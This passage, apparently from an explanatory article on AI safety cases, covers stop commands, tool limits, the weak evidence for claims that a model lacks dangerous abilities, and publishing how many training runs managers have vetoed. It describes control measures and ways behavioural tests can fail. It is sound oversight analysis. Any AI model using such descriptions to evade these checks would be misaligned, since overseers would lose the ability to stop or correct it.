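A developer can already do much of the work on the system around the model. It can list the tools an agent may use, name the person who can stop it, and check that a stop command works. None of this requires a new scientific discovery. The DeepMind reviewers found that several of the most serious gaps were visible on a first reading. Mylius adds that the scenarios from an analysis help a developer understand the risks better, even if it releases a model without a complete safety case.

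Claims about the model itself are much harder to support. The truck's 400 test runs concern one function, and engineers can calculate how often it might fail in similar snow. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to cover tasks that nobody has tried. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's evidence moderately supported narrow claims about the tasks it had chosen, but only weakly supported claims about real use. They also argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. OpenAI acknowledges that unexpected complexity at each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

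If a developer presents both kinds of claim in one diagram, the well-supported ones may make the others look stronger. This adds to the general danger that a structured argument reassures its readers too much. The developer should therefore mark claims about the model's abilities as weakly supported and choose safeguards that do not depend on them. A weak argument is still useful if it leads the developer to limit the system more tightly. The truck company, for example, can't show that its assistant gives sound advice in snow, but it can deny the assistant access to the command system and keep the original warnings on the screen.

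This works only if the people who read the argument sometimes refuse approval. OpenAI could give outsiders some evidence of this by publishing how many training runs its managers have vetoed or changed after reading a safety case, and why.
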